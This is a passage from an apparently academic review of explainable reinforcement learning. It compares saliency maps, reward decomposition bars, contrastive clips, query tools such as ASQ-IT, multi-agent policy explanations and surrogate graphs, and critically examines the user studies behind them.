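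People were right 22.5% of the time with a saliency map on a still image, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, and 53.0% of the time with a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training. For all four goals, the most common answer from people who saw saliency maps was wrong. High-confidence answers were right only about 24% of the time.

These maps were still images, so the speed of the video can't fully explain Huber and colleagues' weak results. Both studies suggest that people learn about an agent's goals from watching it act rather than from seeing what it attends to. But the comparison put saliency maps at a disadvantage. Towers and colleagues used a method called SARFA, which highlights what influenced the agent's next action, but they asked people about the agent's long-term goal rather than asking them to explain that action.

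Testing that properly would require knowing the real reason for the action. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that nobody knows this for a trained neural network, so a heat map can be "plausible, confident, and wrong" without anyone noticing. They rebuilt the Atari 2600 console in software as a system whose workings are completely known. Their two versions match the memory and screen of a standard emulator exactly on all 64 games they support. Unlike the original console, they also let researchers calculate the gradients that many saliency methods need.

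Maier and colleagues have shown that they can trace how a joystick movement affects the screen and compare the result with the known mechanism, but they have not yet used the system to rank saliency methods. When they do, the results will show how well the methods explain the console, not the agents that play on it. A method that fails on the console would be hard to trust on an agent, but one that succeeds could still fail on a neural network.

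Some of the researchers behind the Pacman study had meanwhile kept the summaries but replaced the saliency maps with reward decomposition. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) gives the disappointing results with saliency maps as one reason for the change. It also argues that reward decomposition faithfully represents how the agent decides, whereas a saliency map is an analysis added after training.

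## Reward bars beside still images from a summary (2022)

Reward decomposition directly shows what an agent expected to gain, which someone looking at a saliency map still has to guess. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues tested reward decomposition in two user studies. People who saw reward bars were better at working out what each agent preferred. But the design makes it hard to say how much of the improvement came from the bars, and neither study asked anyone to explain an individual action.

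### One Q-function for each kind of reward

An ordinary agent learns one Q-value for each action in a state. For reward decomposition, the developer first divides the reward into types, such as speed and safety. The agent then learns a separate Q-function for each type c and adds up the results:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

It takes the action with the highest total. Reward bars are a chart of the parts, with one bar for each type of reward.

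Suppose two agents are each driving behind a lorry in the right-hand lane and can stay there or overtake. The table gives invented Q-values.

| Expected reward | Agent A: stay | Agent A: overtake | Agent B: stay | Agent B: overtake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 4 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Keeping right | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Crashing | −1 | −2 | −5 | −1 |
| Total | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

Both agents overtake, and their reward totals are identical. The individual reward bars show that A overtakes to go faster, accepting a slightly higher risk of crashing, while B overtakes because staying behind the lorry is more dangerous.

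Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), proposed using the parts as explanations. They subtract one action's bars from the other's, which for agent A gives +5 for speed, −3 for keeping right and −1 for crashing. When there are many reward types, they shorten the chart to the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages, plus the fewest disadvantages needed to show why those advantages were necessary. For agent A, the reader would see two bars, speed and keeping right, because speed alone outweighs both disadvantages (5 > 3 + 1) and keeping right is enough to show why speed was necessary.

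When they tried this on LunarLander, they were surprised to find that the agent's choice close to the landing site depended almost entirely on shaping rewards, which designers add to guide training. These rewarded the agent for slowing down and for getting closer to the pad. The crash penalty had hardly any influence, even though avoiding a crash should matter most there. The researchers saw the same pattern at most other decisions they checked. Experts could learn this general fact about the agent from explanations of single decisions only because they looked at many of them.

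### Four groups in each study

In Septon and colleagues' first study, four agents drove on a simulated highway and received different rewards for changing lanes, speeding up and driving in the right-most lane. For example, the agent called Fast and Furious earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping right. In the second study, three agents trained to favour normal pills, power pills or blue ghosts played the Atari version of Ms. Pacman.

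The researchers recruited 164 people for each study. After they excluded those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, 127 remained in the highway study and 159 in the Pacman study. Each study had four groups. Two saw important states, chosen by HIGHLIGHTS in the highway study and by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV in the Pacman study, and two saw randomly chosen states. One group in each pair also saw reward bars. Each summary contained eight states in the highway study and five in the Pacman study.

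The groups without bars watched a short video of each selected state, with the ten states before it and the ten after. The groups with bars saw only a still image of each selected state. The bars differ from one state to the next and take time to read, and the saliency study had already suggested that video makes local explanations hard to follow.

The highway chart had bars for all five available actions, but the Pacman chart had bars only for the action the agent chose, because several of the nine joystick moves do the same thing. Pacman participants therefore couldn't compare the chosen action with an alternative, which is possible in the table above.

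For pairs of reward types, participants said which one the agent gave higher priority to, or whether it gave both equal priority. Random guessing would be correct about 33% of the time. Participants also rated their confidence and their satisfaction with what they had seen.

### What improved people's answers

The table shows the comparisons between conditions that differ in the fewest ways. The p-values come from one-sided tests, but those for the highway results would stay below 0.05 if doubled for a two-sided test.

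| Comparison | What differed | Highway | Pacman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important states against random states, no bars | States | Not significant | p = 0.002 |
| Important states against random states, with bars | States | Not significant | Not significant |
| Bars against no bars, random states | Bars and format | p = 0.014 | p < 0.001 |
| Bars against no bars, important states | Bars and format | p = 0.018 | p < 0.001 |

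People with bars and random states also did better than people with important states and no bars (p = 0.017 on the highway and p < 0.001 in Pacman). If a developer could either add bars or choose important states, but not both, these results favour adding the bars, at least for this task. Overall, people with bars did no better with important states than with random ones.

Septon and colleagues nevertheless argue that the full combination helps when an agent's preferences are close, and they present this as a finding in the abstract of the 2023 conference version. The main evidence comes from Fast and Furious. People who had bars and important states were right 55% of the time (95% confidence interval 41% to 69%), compared with 44% (34% to 54%) for those who had bars and random states. Given these intervals, a gap this large would appear about one time in five even if the choice of states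 made no difference.

Another reason for doubt is that the agent called Dazed and Confused also had top rewards of 8 and 5, for changing lanes and keeping right. If close preferences explain the benefit, that agent should show it too, but the paper singles out Fast and Furious.

The other example is the Pacman agent that favoured blue ghosts slightly over normal pills. People who saw important states recognised this preference 31% of the time with bars and 30% without. Those who saw random states did so 20% of the time with bars and 12% without. The choice of states seems to have mattered more than the bars, but even the best group did no better than random guessing among three answers.

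Participants' ratings barely reflected the differences in accuracy. In the highway task, neither confidence nor satisfaction differed between groups. In Pacman, the group that saw random clips without bars was somewhat less satisfied, averaging 4.93 out of 7, while the other three groups averaged between 5.34 and 5.39.

### The bars replaced the motion

Every comparison between bars and no bars also compares still images with video. A Pacman participant without bars saw 105 states per agent as video, while one with bars saw five as still images. The study can't separate the benefit of the bars from the effect of losing motion.

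Losing the video probably made the task harder, because video shows what an agent does next. If so, the bars helped more than the results suggest. But still images may also have helped by giving people time to study each scene without distraction. A group with still images and no bars would have separated the two effects. A group with video and bars would have shown whether people can use both at once.

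The two comparisons in which only the states differed isolate the effect of choosing important ones. Important states helped in Pacman when people watched video, but the researchers found no such benefit when people had still images and reward bars. The still images may be the reason, since the value of an important state may lie largely in what happens before and after it, so the result doesn't establish that good explanations make the choice of states unimportant. One participant who watched video noticed that Pacman "would go for a power pill, eat it and turn around", which a single image could not have shown.

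Anderson and colleagues' tank study gives better evidence that the bars themselves help, because participants with and without bars saw the same game display.

### A question that the bars almost answer

Participants had to say which reward an agent prioritised, and the bars show how much of each reward it expects. A person could often answer by finding the tallest bar. One participant explained that "eating ghosts was a minor section on the graph". Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have suited the task too well, and suggest this as one reason the choice of states mattered so little.

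The answer key makes the problem worse in Pacman. The points for each item don't determine what an agent will pursue, because the maze contains far more normal pills than power pills or ghosts. The researchers therefore decided the correct answers by watching several full games and looking at the agents' Q-values. The bars show parts of those Q-values, so participants who saw the bars saw some of the evidence used to decide the answers.

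On the highway, the correct answers were based on the points each agent earned per event. This is a fairer test, but it uses a different meaning of "cares about". Suppose an agent expects 10 more chances to speed up, at 8 points each, and 20 more lane changes, at 5 points each. Ignoring discounting, its bars would show 80 for speed and 100 for lane changes. Someone who read the chart correctly would choose lane changes and be marked wrong. This may be one reason the bars helped less clearly on the highway.

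In both versions of the task, participants had to infer an agent's general preferences from local explanations of five or eight decisions. The study had no questions that would reveal when this misled them, and none about why an agent had moved left in a particular scene. In Pacman, the bars might not have explained such a move anyway, because a tall bar for normal pills could simply mean that many pills remained in the maze, whichever way the agent turned.

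### What changed after the saliency study

The saliency maps had produced no significant benefit, but several things changed between the studies, so the results do not establish that reward bars are the better local explanation.

| | Saliency study | Reward bar studies |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the explanation | Pixels that contributed to a Q-value | Types of reward that make up a Q-value |
| Format with the explanation | Video | Still images |
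| Format without it | The same video | Video |
| Main tasks | Choose the objects that matter to an agent; choose the better agent | Choose the reward an agent cares about more |

The saliency study had the cleaner comparison, because the reward bar studies removed two obstacles at once by using still explanations and asking questions that suited them.

Septon and colleagues think the content mattered because people can infer a preference more easily from a reward than from a highlighted area. This is plausible, but a fair test would present both explanations on the same still images and include some questions that favour each one. For example, saliency maps ought to be more useful for judging whether an agent had noticed a particular ghost.

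### Whether the bars match the agent

Septon and colleagues' argument that reward decomposition is faithful to the agent is only partly right, because of how they trained the agents.

They used a method called hybrid reward architecture (HRA), which updates each Q-function independently. After a step, it moves Q_c towards

r_c + γ max Q_c(s′, a′)

where r_c is the reward of type c that the agent just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Each type of reward therefore has its own best next action. In the overtaking example, the speed bar might assume that the car will stay in the fast lane, while the bar for keeping right assumes that it will pull straight back in. The car can't do both, so the bars together overstate what it will receive.

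Juozapaitis and colleagues showed how badly this can go wrong in a small grid with gold, treasure and cliffs. Their HRA agent reached the cell just below the treasure, then kept walking into a wall until time ran out. Its Q-values for treasure were calculated as if it would collect the treasure later, and its Q-values for gold as if it would go back for the gold. Collecting the treasure would have ended the game, so waiting always appeared to be worth more. By solving the grid exactly, the researchers confirmed that the agent's separate Q-values were far from the true ones.

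They recommend a different update:

r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺)

Here a⁺ is the action with the highest total, so every part is based on the same future behaviour. They proved that when the agent stores its Q-values in a table, this method converges to the correct value for every reward type, given enough exploration. They also adapted it to neural networks, but have no such proof for them.

HRA agents can still perform well. In a check on the highway, Septon and colleagues' decomposed agent earned an average reward of 39, compared with 38 for an ordinary one. But this measures only how well the agent drives, and Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that the parts can be wrong even when their total leads to good choices. The bars in the user studies accurately show the numbers the agents added up to pick an action, but those numbers may not match the rewards the agents would go on to collect. For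 example, a tall bar for blue ghosts could correctly explain why the agent turned left even if the agent would not go on to eat many ghosts.

### What the agent will do next

Even accurate bars can be hard to interpret without knowing the agent's plans. In *Hierarchical goals contextualize local reward decomposition explanations*, Rietz, Magg and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated robot to visit one target on its left and another on its right, in either order. An obstacle stood in the way of the left target. When the robot was halfway between the targets, its bars showed that it slightly preferred going right and gave almost no weight to the obstacle.

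An observer could infer that the robot would carry on to the right, but the bars are also consistent with it taking one step and turning back towards the obstacle. When the researchers changed the state so that the right-hand target counted as visited, the bars for the obstacle grew, even though the robot was in the same place.

Their solution is a two-level agent. The upper level picks a destination, and the lower level picks each move. The display shows the destination next to the bars for the move, so an observer can see that an obstacle should matter because it lies on the robot's route. This adds a short account of what the agent is currently trying to do, which falls between a summary and a local explanation. Rietz and colleagues compared the displays but left a user study to future work.

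They also found that the Q-values for avoiding the obstacle kept changing long after the robot was succeeding nearly every time. Two developers who stopped training at different points could have equally successful robots with noticeably different bars.

Another approach splits a Q-value according to when the agent expects the rewards. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) observes that bars for coins and treasure chests don't show when the agent expects to collect either. The bars could be identical for an agent that expects a large reward soon and one that expects many small rewards later.

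Towers and colleagues included a version of this in their 2025 study of Ms. Pacman agents. Participants saw a chart and a written description of the rewards expected in each of the next 40 steps, and identified the agent's goal 34.9% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Most of the improvement over chance came from the agent trained to lose a life quickly, which people identified 50.5% of the time. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so participants only had to notice the minus sign. Accuracy for the other three goals was close to chance. Participants also gave this explanation the lowest ratings for understanding. The study didn't test bars labelled by type of reward, which would have made the question trivial by naming the goal.

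### Later combinations of bars and selected moments

Saulières names six works that combine reward decomposition with other kinds of explanation. One of them, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023), again used the highway environment. People correctly identified 31% of preferences from a plain summary, 45% from reward bars, and 64% from reward bars with a video of what would have happened after a different action. The paper reports no significance test for the difference between the plain summary and the reward bars.

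*A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Laufer and colleagues, 2023) describes XRL-DINE, a tool that explains to software engineers the decisions of agents that adjust a running system, such as a web application. The researchers combined two methods for much the same reasons that one would add explanations to summaries. Reward decomposition explains decisions, but engineers still have to find the ones worth examining. Sequeira and Gervasio's statistics identify notable moments but don't show whether the agent acted for the right reasons. XRL-DINE uses the statistics to pick the moments and reward bars to explain them.

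The tool also adjusts for bars that are tall for every action. For each type of reward, it subtracts the lowest action's value from every action's value. In the overtaking example, agent A's bars for speed would change from 4 and 9 to 0 and 5, leaving only the part that could affect the choice. This hides how good the agent's situation is overall, so the dashboard shows both the original and adjusted bars.

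In the journal version of the paper, Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2024) compared engineers who had the tool with engineers who didn't, 73 in total. They asked concrete questions about the agent's decisions, which comes closer to testing local explanations than asking about its general preferences. But the control group had neither the bars nor the selected moments, so the comparison can't show what each contributed.

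### When rewards do not divide into meaningful parts

This method depends on a reward that is the sum of parts people understand. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) formally states the assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of components, which makes the Q-value the same weighted sum of the components' Q-values. The paper argues that this isn't very restrictive, since each component can be a complicated function of the state.

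That is true mathematically, but a complicated component may not make a useful bar. Suppose a car earns points for speed only while it is in the right-hand lane. A developer can treat "speed in the right-hand lane" as one component, but its bar won't show whether the agent changed lanes to go faster or to be in the right-hand lane. If an agent's only reward is for winning a game, there is just one bar, and it shows only the ordinary Q-value.

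Software can divide a reward automatically, but a division that adds up correctly may still be useless. It could, for example, split every reward into two equal halves. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) tries to avoid this by requiring that no part is trivial and that the agent can obtain each part without the others. This makes the parts distinct, but someone still has to work out what each one means.

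*TalkToAgent* (2025) gives that job to a language model. The model receives the code that calculates the reward and a short description of the system, then rewrites the code as separate components and gives each a short name. This could save developers a lot of work. But readers will rely on the names, and a component called "safety" that mostly measures smooth movement would mislead them even if every number in the chart were correct.

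Even well-chosen reward types don't show what information the agent used. In the tank study, the agent's own health was crucial to the tenth decision, but none of the six reward bars represented it, and everyone who saw only the bars mispredicted that decision. Reward bars for the brain-injury agent would have the same limitation. They could separate expected survival from expected changes in the SOFA score, so a doctor could see that the agent chose a treatment mainly for survival, but not which of the patient's measurements had led to the survival estimate.

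## Contrasts and explanations on request (2021 to 2025)

Saliency maps and reward bars both give a viewer more to take in at every state of a summary. After their saliency study, Huber and colleagues proposed starting with only the summary, which had given people a fairly good idea of each agent's goals, and letting the viewer request a saliency map if she wondered what the agent was attending to at some moment. They point out that this would reduce her mental effort but wouldn't help her interpret the map, so they also planned to add written explanations. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* similarly suggests a suite of explanations that a system would present according to the context and the user's goals.

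Since then, researchers have built several tools that answer questions about agents or contrast an action with an alternative. Each of their studies tests only part of the proposal.

### Asking a robot when it acts

In *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, Hayes and Shah (2017) had already described robots that answer general and targeted questions from the people working with them. If someone asks when the robot takes a certain action, the system separates the states where the robot takes it from those where it doesn't. The system describes every state using true-or-false features, looks for a short logical expression that distinguishes the two groups, and turns it into a sentence.

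Suppose a driving agent brakes whenever a car is close ahead, on wet roads and dry ones, and never brakes when the road ahead is clear. The braking states are

(close ∧ wet) ∨ (close ∧ ¬wet)

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". This simplifies to "close", so the answer is "The agent brakes when a car is close ahead."

That pattern may not be why the agent braked on a particular occasion. If the cars close ahead always had their brake lights on, the agent might have responded to the lights. The answer could include brake lights only if someone had made them one of the features.

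### Turning a question into a search for clips

*ASQ-IT*, by Amitai, Avni and Amir, describes a system that answers queries about an agent with video. The system's developers first run the agent in a simulator and save the recordings. An expert writes functions that label each frame with simple facts, such as which lane the agent's car is in and whether it is behind another car. A viewer then uses menus to describe the first frame, the last frame and a condition on what happens in between. The highway version allows 30,000 different queries. In pilot studies, people could type whatever they liked, but many requests, such as "The Frog can jump longer", were too vague to search for.

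Suppose a viewer wants clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, ends in lane 4, and at some point is no longer behind a car. The system translates this into a formula in temporal logic, which describes how facts change over time:

(lane 1 ∧ behind) ∧ F ¬behind ∧ F G lane 4

F means "at some point" and G means "from then on". Because a clip ends, "F G lane 4" means only that the last frame is in lane 4.

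The system converts the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the labels one frame at a time and signals when they fit the pattern. Here is an invented recording:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Behind a car | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The system reads forward to frame 5, the first frame where a matching clip could end. It then reads backwards with a reversed automaton until it finds a suitable start at frame 3. The viewer sees frames 3 to 5, and the search continues from frame 6. The real system also sets a minimum and maximum clip length. Searching takes about a fifth of a second.

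The resulting summary shows clips chosen based on the viewer's question rather than an importance score. The system has no access to the agent's Q-values or network, so it doesn't give reasons for the agent's actions, and the viewer has to infer them by comparing clips.

The first user study tested whether people without training in logic could use the menus. Forty people took part, and the researchers analysed the answers of 38. After about ten minutes of instruction, participants answered six multiple-choice questions in which they matched queries with clips or written descriptions. On four questions, about 90% chose correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from misunderstanding the condition on the middle of the clip.

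### Finding a fault by asking

In the second study, 13 graduate students tried to find out what made a driving agent misbehave. The agent drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, then switched to a policy that tried to hit other cars. Eight students used ASQ-IT, and five used 40 clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. After a practice task with a different agent, they watched two videos of the fault, suggested possible triggers and checked them with ASQ-IT or the clips. Students earned three points for the exact trigger and one point for a partly correct answer.

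| Tool | Average score before checking | Average final score | Students who ended with the exact trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQ-IT | 1.0 | 1.9 | 4 of 8 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1 of 5 |

The scores are weak evidence for the clear advantage that the researchers see for ASQ-IT. The groups were too small for a statistical test, and the ASQ-IT group started lower, so it had more room to improve. The scoring also disadvantaged the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV group, where three of the five students started with two points. Students received two points at first if they listed the exact trigger among several guesses, but they had to choose a single trigger at the end, so they could only rise to three or fall to one or zero.

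The way the students worked is more informative. One ASQ-IT user suspected that the trigger was being in lane 2 and above a car. The student requested clips with both conditions, then clips with the car above another in any lane, and also checked whether lane 2 alone could be the trigger. Students with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV couldn't make such comparisons. Three gave up the correct trigger for a broader one, and one remarked that even 100 videos of the behaviour wouldn't help "because I need to refute".

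The study also had a known reason for the agent's behaviour, which the saliency and reward bar studies lacked. The researchers had programmed the switch themselves, so a student who named the exact trigger knew why the agent had started driving badly.

Clips found by a query can still give a false impression of how the agent usually performs. The same student asked for clips that ended in lane 1 to see whether the agent could get there or would crash. The experimenter had to explain that the tool returns only clips that match the query, so failed attempts would never appear. A viewer who didn't know this might conclude that the agent always succeeds. The tool showed up to four random matches at a time. A count of successful and failed attempts beside them would have answered the student's question better.

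### Where two agents part ways

Someone choosing between two agents can let the agents' differences determine what she sees. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, point out that two good agents may treat the same states as important and act identically in them. Their HIGHLIGHTS summaries would then look alike even if the agents behave differently elsewhere. The DISAGREEMENTS algorithm looks for those differences:

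1. One agent, the Leader, plays the game. In each state, the algorithm checks what the other agent, the Disagreer, would do.
2. If the two would act differently, the algorithm saves the state and lets the Disagreer play on from there for a fixed number of steps.
3. It then restores the saved state, and the Leader continues with its own choice.
4. After ten games, the agents swap roles, because the Leader determines which situations arise.

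This usually produces far too many disagreements to watch, so the algorithm ranks them. It rescales each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1, then defines the value of a state, V(s), as the sum of the two agents' highest rescaled Q-values there. The importance of a disagreement is

| V(s_L) − V(s_D) |

where s_L and s_D are the states that the Leader and the Disagreer have reached by the end of the clip. Suppose the Leader ends up in a clear lane, which the agents value at 0.9 and 0.8, while the Disagreer is stuck behind a lorry, which they value at 0.5 and 0.4. The importance is 1.7 − 0.9 = 0.8. If the two cars merely pass a lorry on opposite sides and arrive at the same place, it is 0.

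The summary shows the five highest-ranking disagreements, after removing clips that overlap too much. Both agents appear on the same screen, so the viewer can see them diverge and follow what happens to each.

Amitai and Amir tested this by asking 74 people to choose the better Frogger agent in each of three pairs. One group saw disagreements, and the other saw a separate HIGHLIGHTS summary of each agent. The disagreement group did significantly better on all three pairs. Some people in the HIGHLIGHTS group thought the best agent was indecisive, probably because one of its five clips showed it jumping back and forth between logs. The correct answer for one pair is doubtful, since the two agents averaged 55,000 and 50,000 points over only ten games. The disagreement group also saw both agents on one screen, so some or all of its advantage may have come from that rather than from the choice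 of disagreements.

In a second experiment, 45 people used both kinds of summary to judge which of two highway agents showed a trait, such as keeping its distance, more strongly. The disagreement summaries helped significantly in one of the two comparisons, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one agent happened to show it only in the bottom lane. In the other, the disagreement summaries gave a misleading impression on one question. The agent that tended to keep its distance had an empty lane in those clips, so it drove fast and looked less considerate than the other agent. Participants had no clear preference between the methods.

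Each clip in these summaries shows the decisions two agents made in one state and what followed, and the five clips together describe how the policies differ. The whole outcome shouldn't be attributed to the first decision, because each agent follows its own policy for the rest of the clip and they may disagree several more times. The summary also omits behaviour the agents share, so if both drive through red lights, no clip will show it. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) collects disagreements in the same way and uses them to compare what agents prefer.

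### The action the agent did not take

Amitai and colleagues adapted the method to a single agent in COViz, which produced the videos of alternative actions in their highway study. At every step of a simulated run, COViz makes the agent take its second-best action, lets it follow its usual policy until it has passed through seven states, and then returns it to the original state. In the videos, a green car shows what the agent did and a red car shows what would have happened if it had taken its second-best action.

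This isolates one decision better than DISAGREEMENTS does, because the same policy controls both cars after the first action. But the agent often steers straight back to its original path. When the researchers chose states by the gap between Q-values, the two paths were almost identical. They therefore ranked states by the difference in value between the two end points and showed the top four for each agent. This ranking favours decisions that are hard to reverse, which may not be typical of the agent's driving.

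Two studies tested COViz by asking people which of two rewards an agent gave more weight. In the first, each of 115 people saw one kind of display. In the second, each of 49 people used all three kinds of explanation.

| Display | Correct answers, first study | Correct answers, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Summary without explanations | 31% | Not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
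| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination did significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies. Practice may have helped in the second, where everyone saw the combination last, but the first study doesn't have this problem. The effect of the bars' content is harder to rule out, because the paper describes the bars-only display as showing the chosen action, while the combined display had bars for both actions. If that description is accurate, some of the gain may have come from comparing two sets of bars rather than from adding the video.

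The combination helped participants most, but in the second study 53% ranked it last and 57% ranked COViz first. One participant called it "too confusing". Amitai and colleagues suspect that it overloaded people mentally, and suggest revealing the information gradually and letting viewers control how much they see at once.

Their own results suggest a risk in doing that. If viewers followed their preferences, many would watch only the video, and people scored more than 20 percentage points lower with the video alone than with both the video and explanations. Viewers also might not notice what they were missing. In the first study, the group without explanations had the lowest accuracy but gave the highest average satisfaction rating, although the differences in satisfaction weren't significant.

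### Questions about teams of robots

*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) summarises behaviour in a chart of which robots complete each task and in what order. To make the chart, the researchers describe states using features such as whether a robot has detected a victim, count how often one state leads to another, and find the most probable route from start to finish. For three search-and-rescue robots, this reduced 63 states and 577 transitions to three columns, which show two robots rescuing the victim, two removing an obstacle, and a drone putting out a fire.

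Even the most probable route may be unlikely. If a route has seven steps and the robots take each with a probability of 80%, they will follow the whole route only 21% of the time, but a reader of the chart could easily assume that they nearly always follow it.

The same paper extends Hayes and Shah's method to answer three types of question: when robots do something, why they don't do it in a given state, and what they do under given conditions. A filter limits the answers to robots and features that are relevant to the task, according to rules that people supply. Without it, the answer to "When does the drone rescue the victim?" includes irrelevant details about the fire and the obstacle, and omits the ground robot that has to help. The filter makes answers clearer, but if the drone's policy did depend on the fire, a rule that fires are irrelevant to rescues would hide that dependence.

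The same 116 people took part in separate trials of the two parts. They answered an average of 1.8 out of 2 questions correctly with charts and 0.9 with an animation of the same route. With filtered answers, they got 5.2 out of 6 right, and with unfiltered ones, 2.3. Many of these questions were about what a robot would do on a particular map, so they tested whether people could apply an explanation to a specific case.

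Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, turned to robots that each act on a limited view, without a shared clock. Their summary is a Hasse diagram, which has an arrow from one task to another only if the first must have come earlier. Suppose robot 1 does task A, robot 2 does task B, and then they do task C together. A and B each have an arrow to C, but no arrow connects them, because the robots' separate records don't show which came first.

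The system uses the same diagrams to answer questions. It uses "must" for conditions it can confirm and "may" for tasks whose order is unknown, so an answer might state that task B "may need to be completed" before robot 1 does task A. This is one of the few methods that show readers where the evidence is inconclusive, but its answers can contain little definite information. For four warehouse robots with 19 tasks, the answers to "when" questions contained 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones.

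This time the researchers ran two studies. In one, twenty people answered questions about summaries, averaging 4.25 out of 6 with the new diagrams and 3.1 with a separate graph for each robot. In the other, twenty-one people used the question-answering system and did significantly better on all three types of question than with answers that simply merged what was known about each robot. Those merged answers never included "may", so the comparison mainly shows that people benefit from knowing which conditions are uncertain.

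The summaries in the study showed the three most common plans and how often each occurred in 100 runs, information that video summaries usually lack. Ranking plans by frequency works only if some plans recur, and in the largest search-and-rescue test, with nine robots and seven tasks, all 100 runs produced different diagrams.

Neither paper gave anyone a summary together with answers to questions. A chart might help a reader think of better questions, or it might lead her to assume the agent always follows the most likely plan and to interpret every answer on that basis.

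### What readers do not ask

The researchers in the ASQ-IT study told the students what fault the agent had. Someone checking a new agent is unlikely to ask about a blind spot she has no reason to suspect. She may also be unable to ask about it. Participants in the first ASQ-IT study wanted to see how the agent dealt with obstacles, merging lanes and emergency vehicles, but the researchers found these situations difficult or impossible to express in the system's logic.

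Watching a summary first could give people ideas for questions. Amitai, Avni and Amir imagine people beginning with HIGHLIGHTS and then using ASQ-IT to explore further, with saliency maps or reward bars to explain the decisions in the clips. But a summary may narrow what people ask about. In the fault study, students who had watched HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips based their ideas on examples they had seen, while three of the eight ASQ-IT users considered things that no example had suggested, such as speed. Relying on examples would work badly if the summary left out the problem, but it worked well in this study, where four of the five HIGHLIGHTS-DIV students named the correct trigger among their first ideas, compared with two of the eight ASQ-IT users.

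Asking questions can also reinforce a mistake. One ASQ-IT user became more confident in an answer that was only partly right, which the researchers attribute to confirmation bias. Other people may not ask any questions. The researchers chose graduate students for this study partly because people recruited online usually want to finish quickly and need a reason to explore. A busy doctor might also be reluctant to spend time exploring.

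But people may not read an explanation that is shown automatically. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made yes-or-no decisions with advice from an AI system. They often spent very little time on the explanations, and some clearly didn't look at them in detail. A literature review, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* (2022), concludes that the best way to provide explanations depends on the setting. People using AI drawing tools want information only when they ask for it, while people in self-driving cars need prompt, automatic explanations. The review recommends making extra detail available on request in most cases.

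None of the agent studies above compared showing an explanation on request with showing the same explanation all the time. *Less or More* (2025) comes closer, although it tested recommendations from a language model on very small devices. It compared explanations that were always visible with adaptive ones, which appeared only some of the time. Both kinds made people slower to choose a recommendation than no explanation did, but improved their ratings of how well they understood the reasons. The adaptive explanations appeared without people asking for them, so the study can't show how often people would have asked.

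A direct test for agents would give two groups the same summary and local explanations, with the explanations always visible to one group and behind a button for the other. The researchers would then need to ask about a fault they hadn't mentioned, and record whether the people in the button group who missed it had ever pressed the button.

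## One simplified model read as a whole or at a single state (2019 to 2025)

A surrogate model, a simpler model fitted to imitate an agent's policy, might serve as both a summary and a source of local explanations. A reader could study the whole model to learn the agent's strategy, then look up one state to learn why the agent chooses its action there. Saulières counts 34 works that build surrogates, of which 17 use decision trees and nine use other kinds of graph.

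Such an explanation describes the surrogate, so it is true of the agent only where the two agree. Researchers often measure this agreement as fidelity, the share of states in which both choose the same action.

### Grouping states into a graph

*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) turns a policy into an abstract policy graph. Each node stands for a set of states that the agent treats alike, and its label gives the action the agent takes there. Arrows show which nodes may come next and how probable each one is.

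The algorithm starts with recorded steps and sorts them by the agent's action. Within each group, it looks for yes-or-no features that make a large difference to the future reward the agent expects. The importance of a feature f is

I(f) = (V₀ − V₁) √(p₀p₁)

Here V₀ and V₁ are the average expected rewards in states without and with the feature, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the group's states without and with it. The algorithm splits a group in two on the feature whose importance has the largest absolute value, and repeats this until no feature's importance exceeds a chosen threshold. It then counts how often the recorded steps lead from each node to every other node.

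In one of Topin and Veloso's examples, an agent has to make item 1, which requires items 3 and 4. Item 3 also requires item 4, and making anything uses up its ingredients. The agent loses one point for every step except the last. Starting with nothing, it makes item 4, then item 3, then another item 4, then item 1. It never needs item 2.

Sorting the eight unfinished states by action gives three groups. The group in which the agent makes item 4 mixes two stages of the work. The agent expects −3 points if it doesn't yet have item 3 and −1 if it does, so the importance of item 3 is 2 × 0.5 = 1, ignoring the sign. With a threshold below 1, the algorithm splits this group, and the graph has four nodes, one for each step of the recipe.

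A reader can follow the arrows to see the agent's overall strategy. To explain one action, she finds the node for the agent's current state and sees which features the algorithm used to create it. According to Topin and Veloso, changing one of these features would put the agent in a different node, while changing any other feature would not affect the agent.

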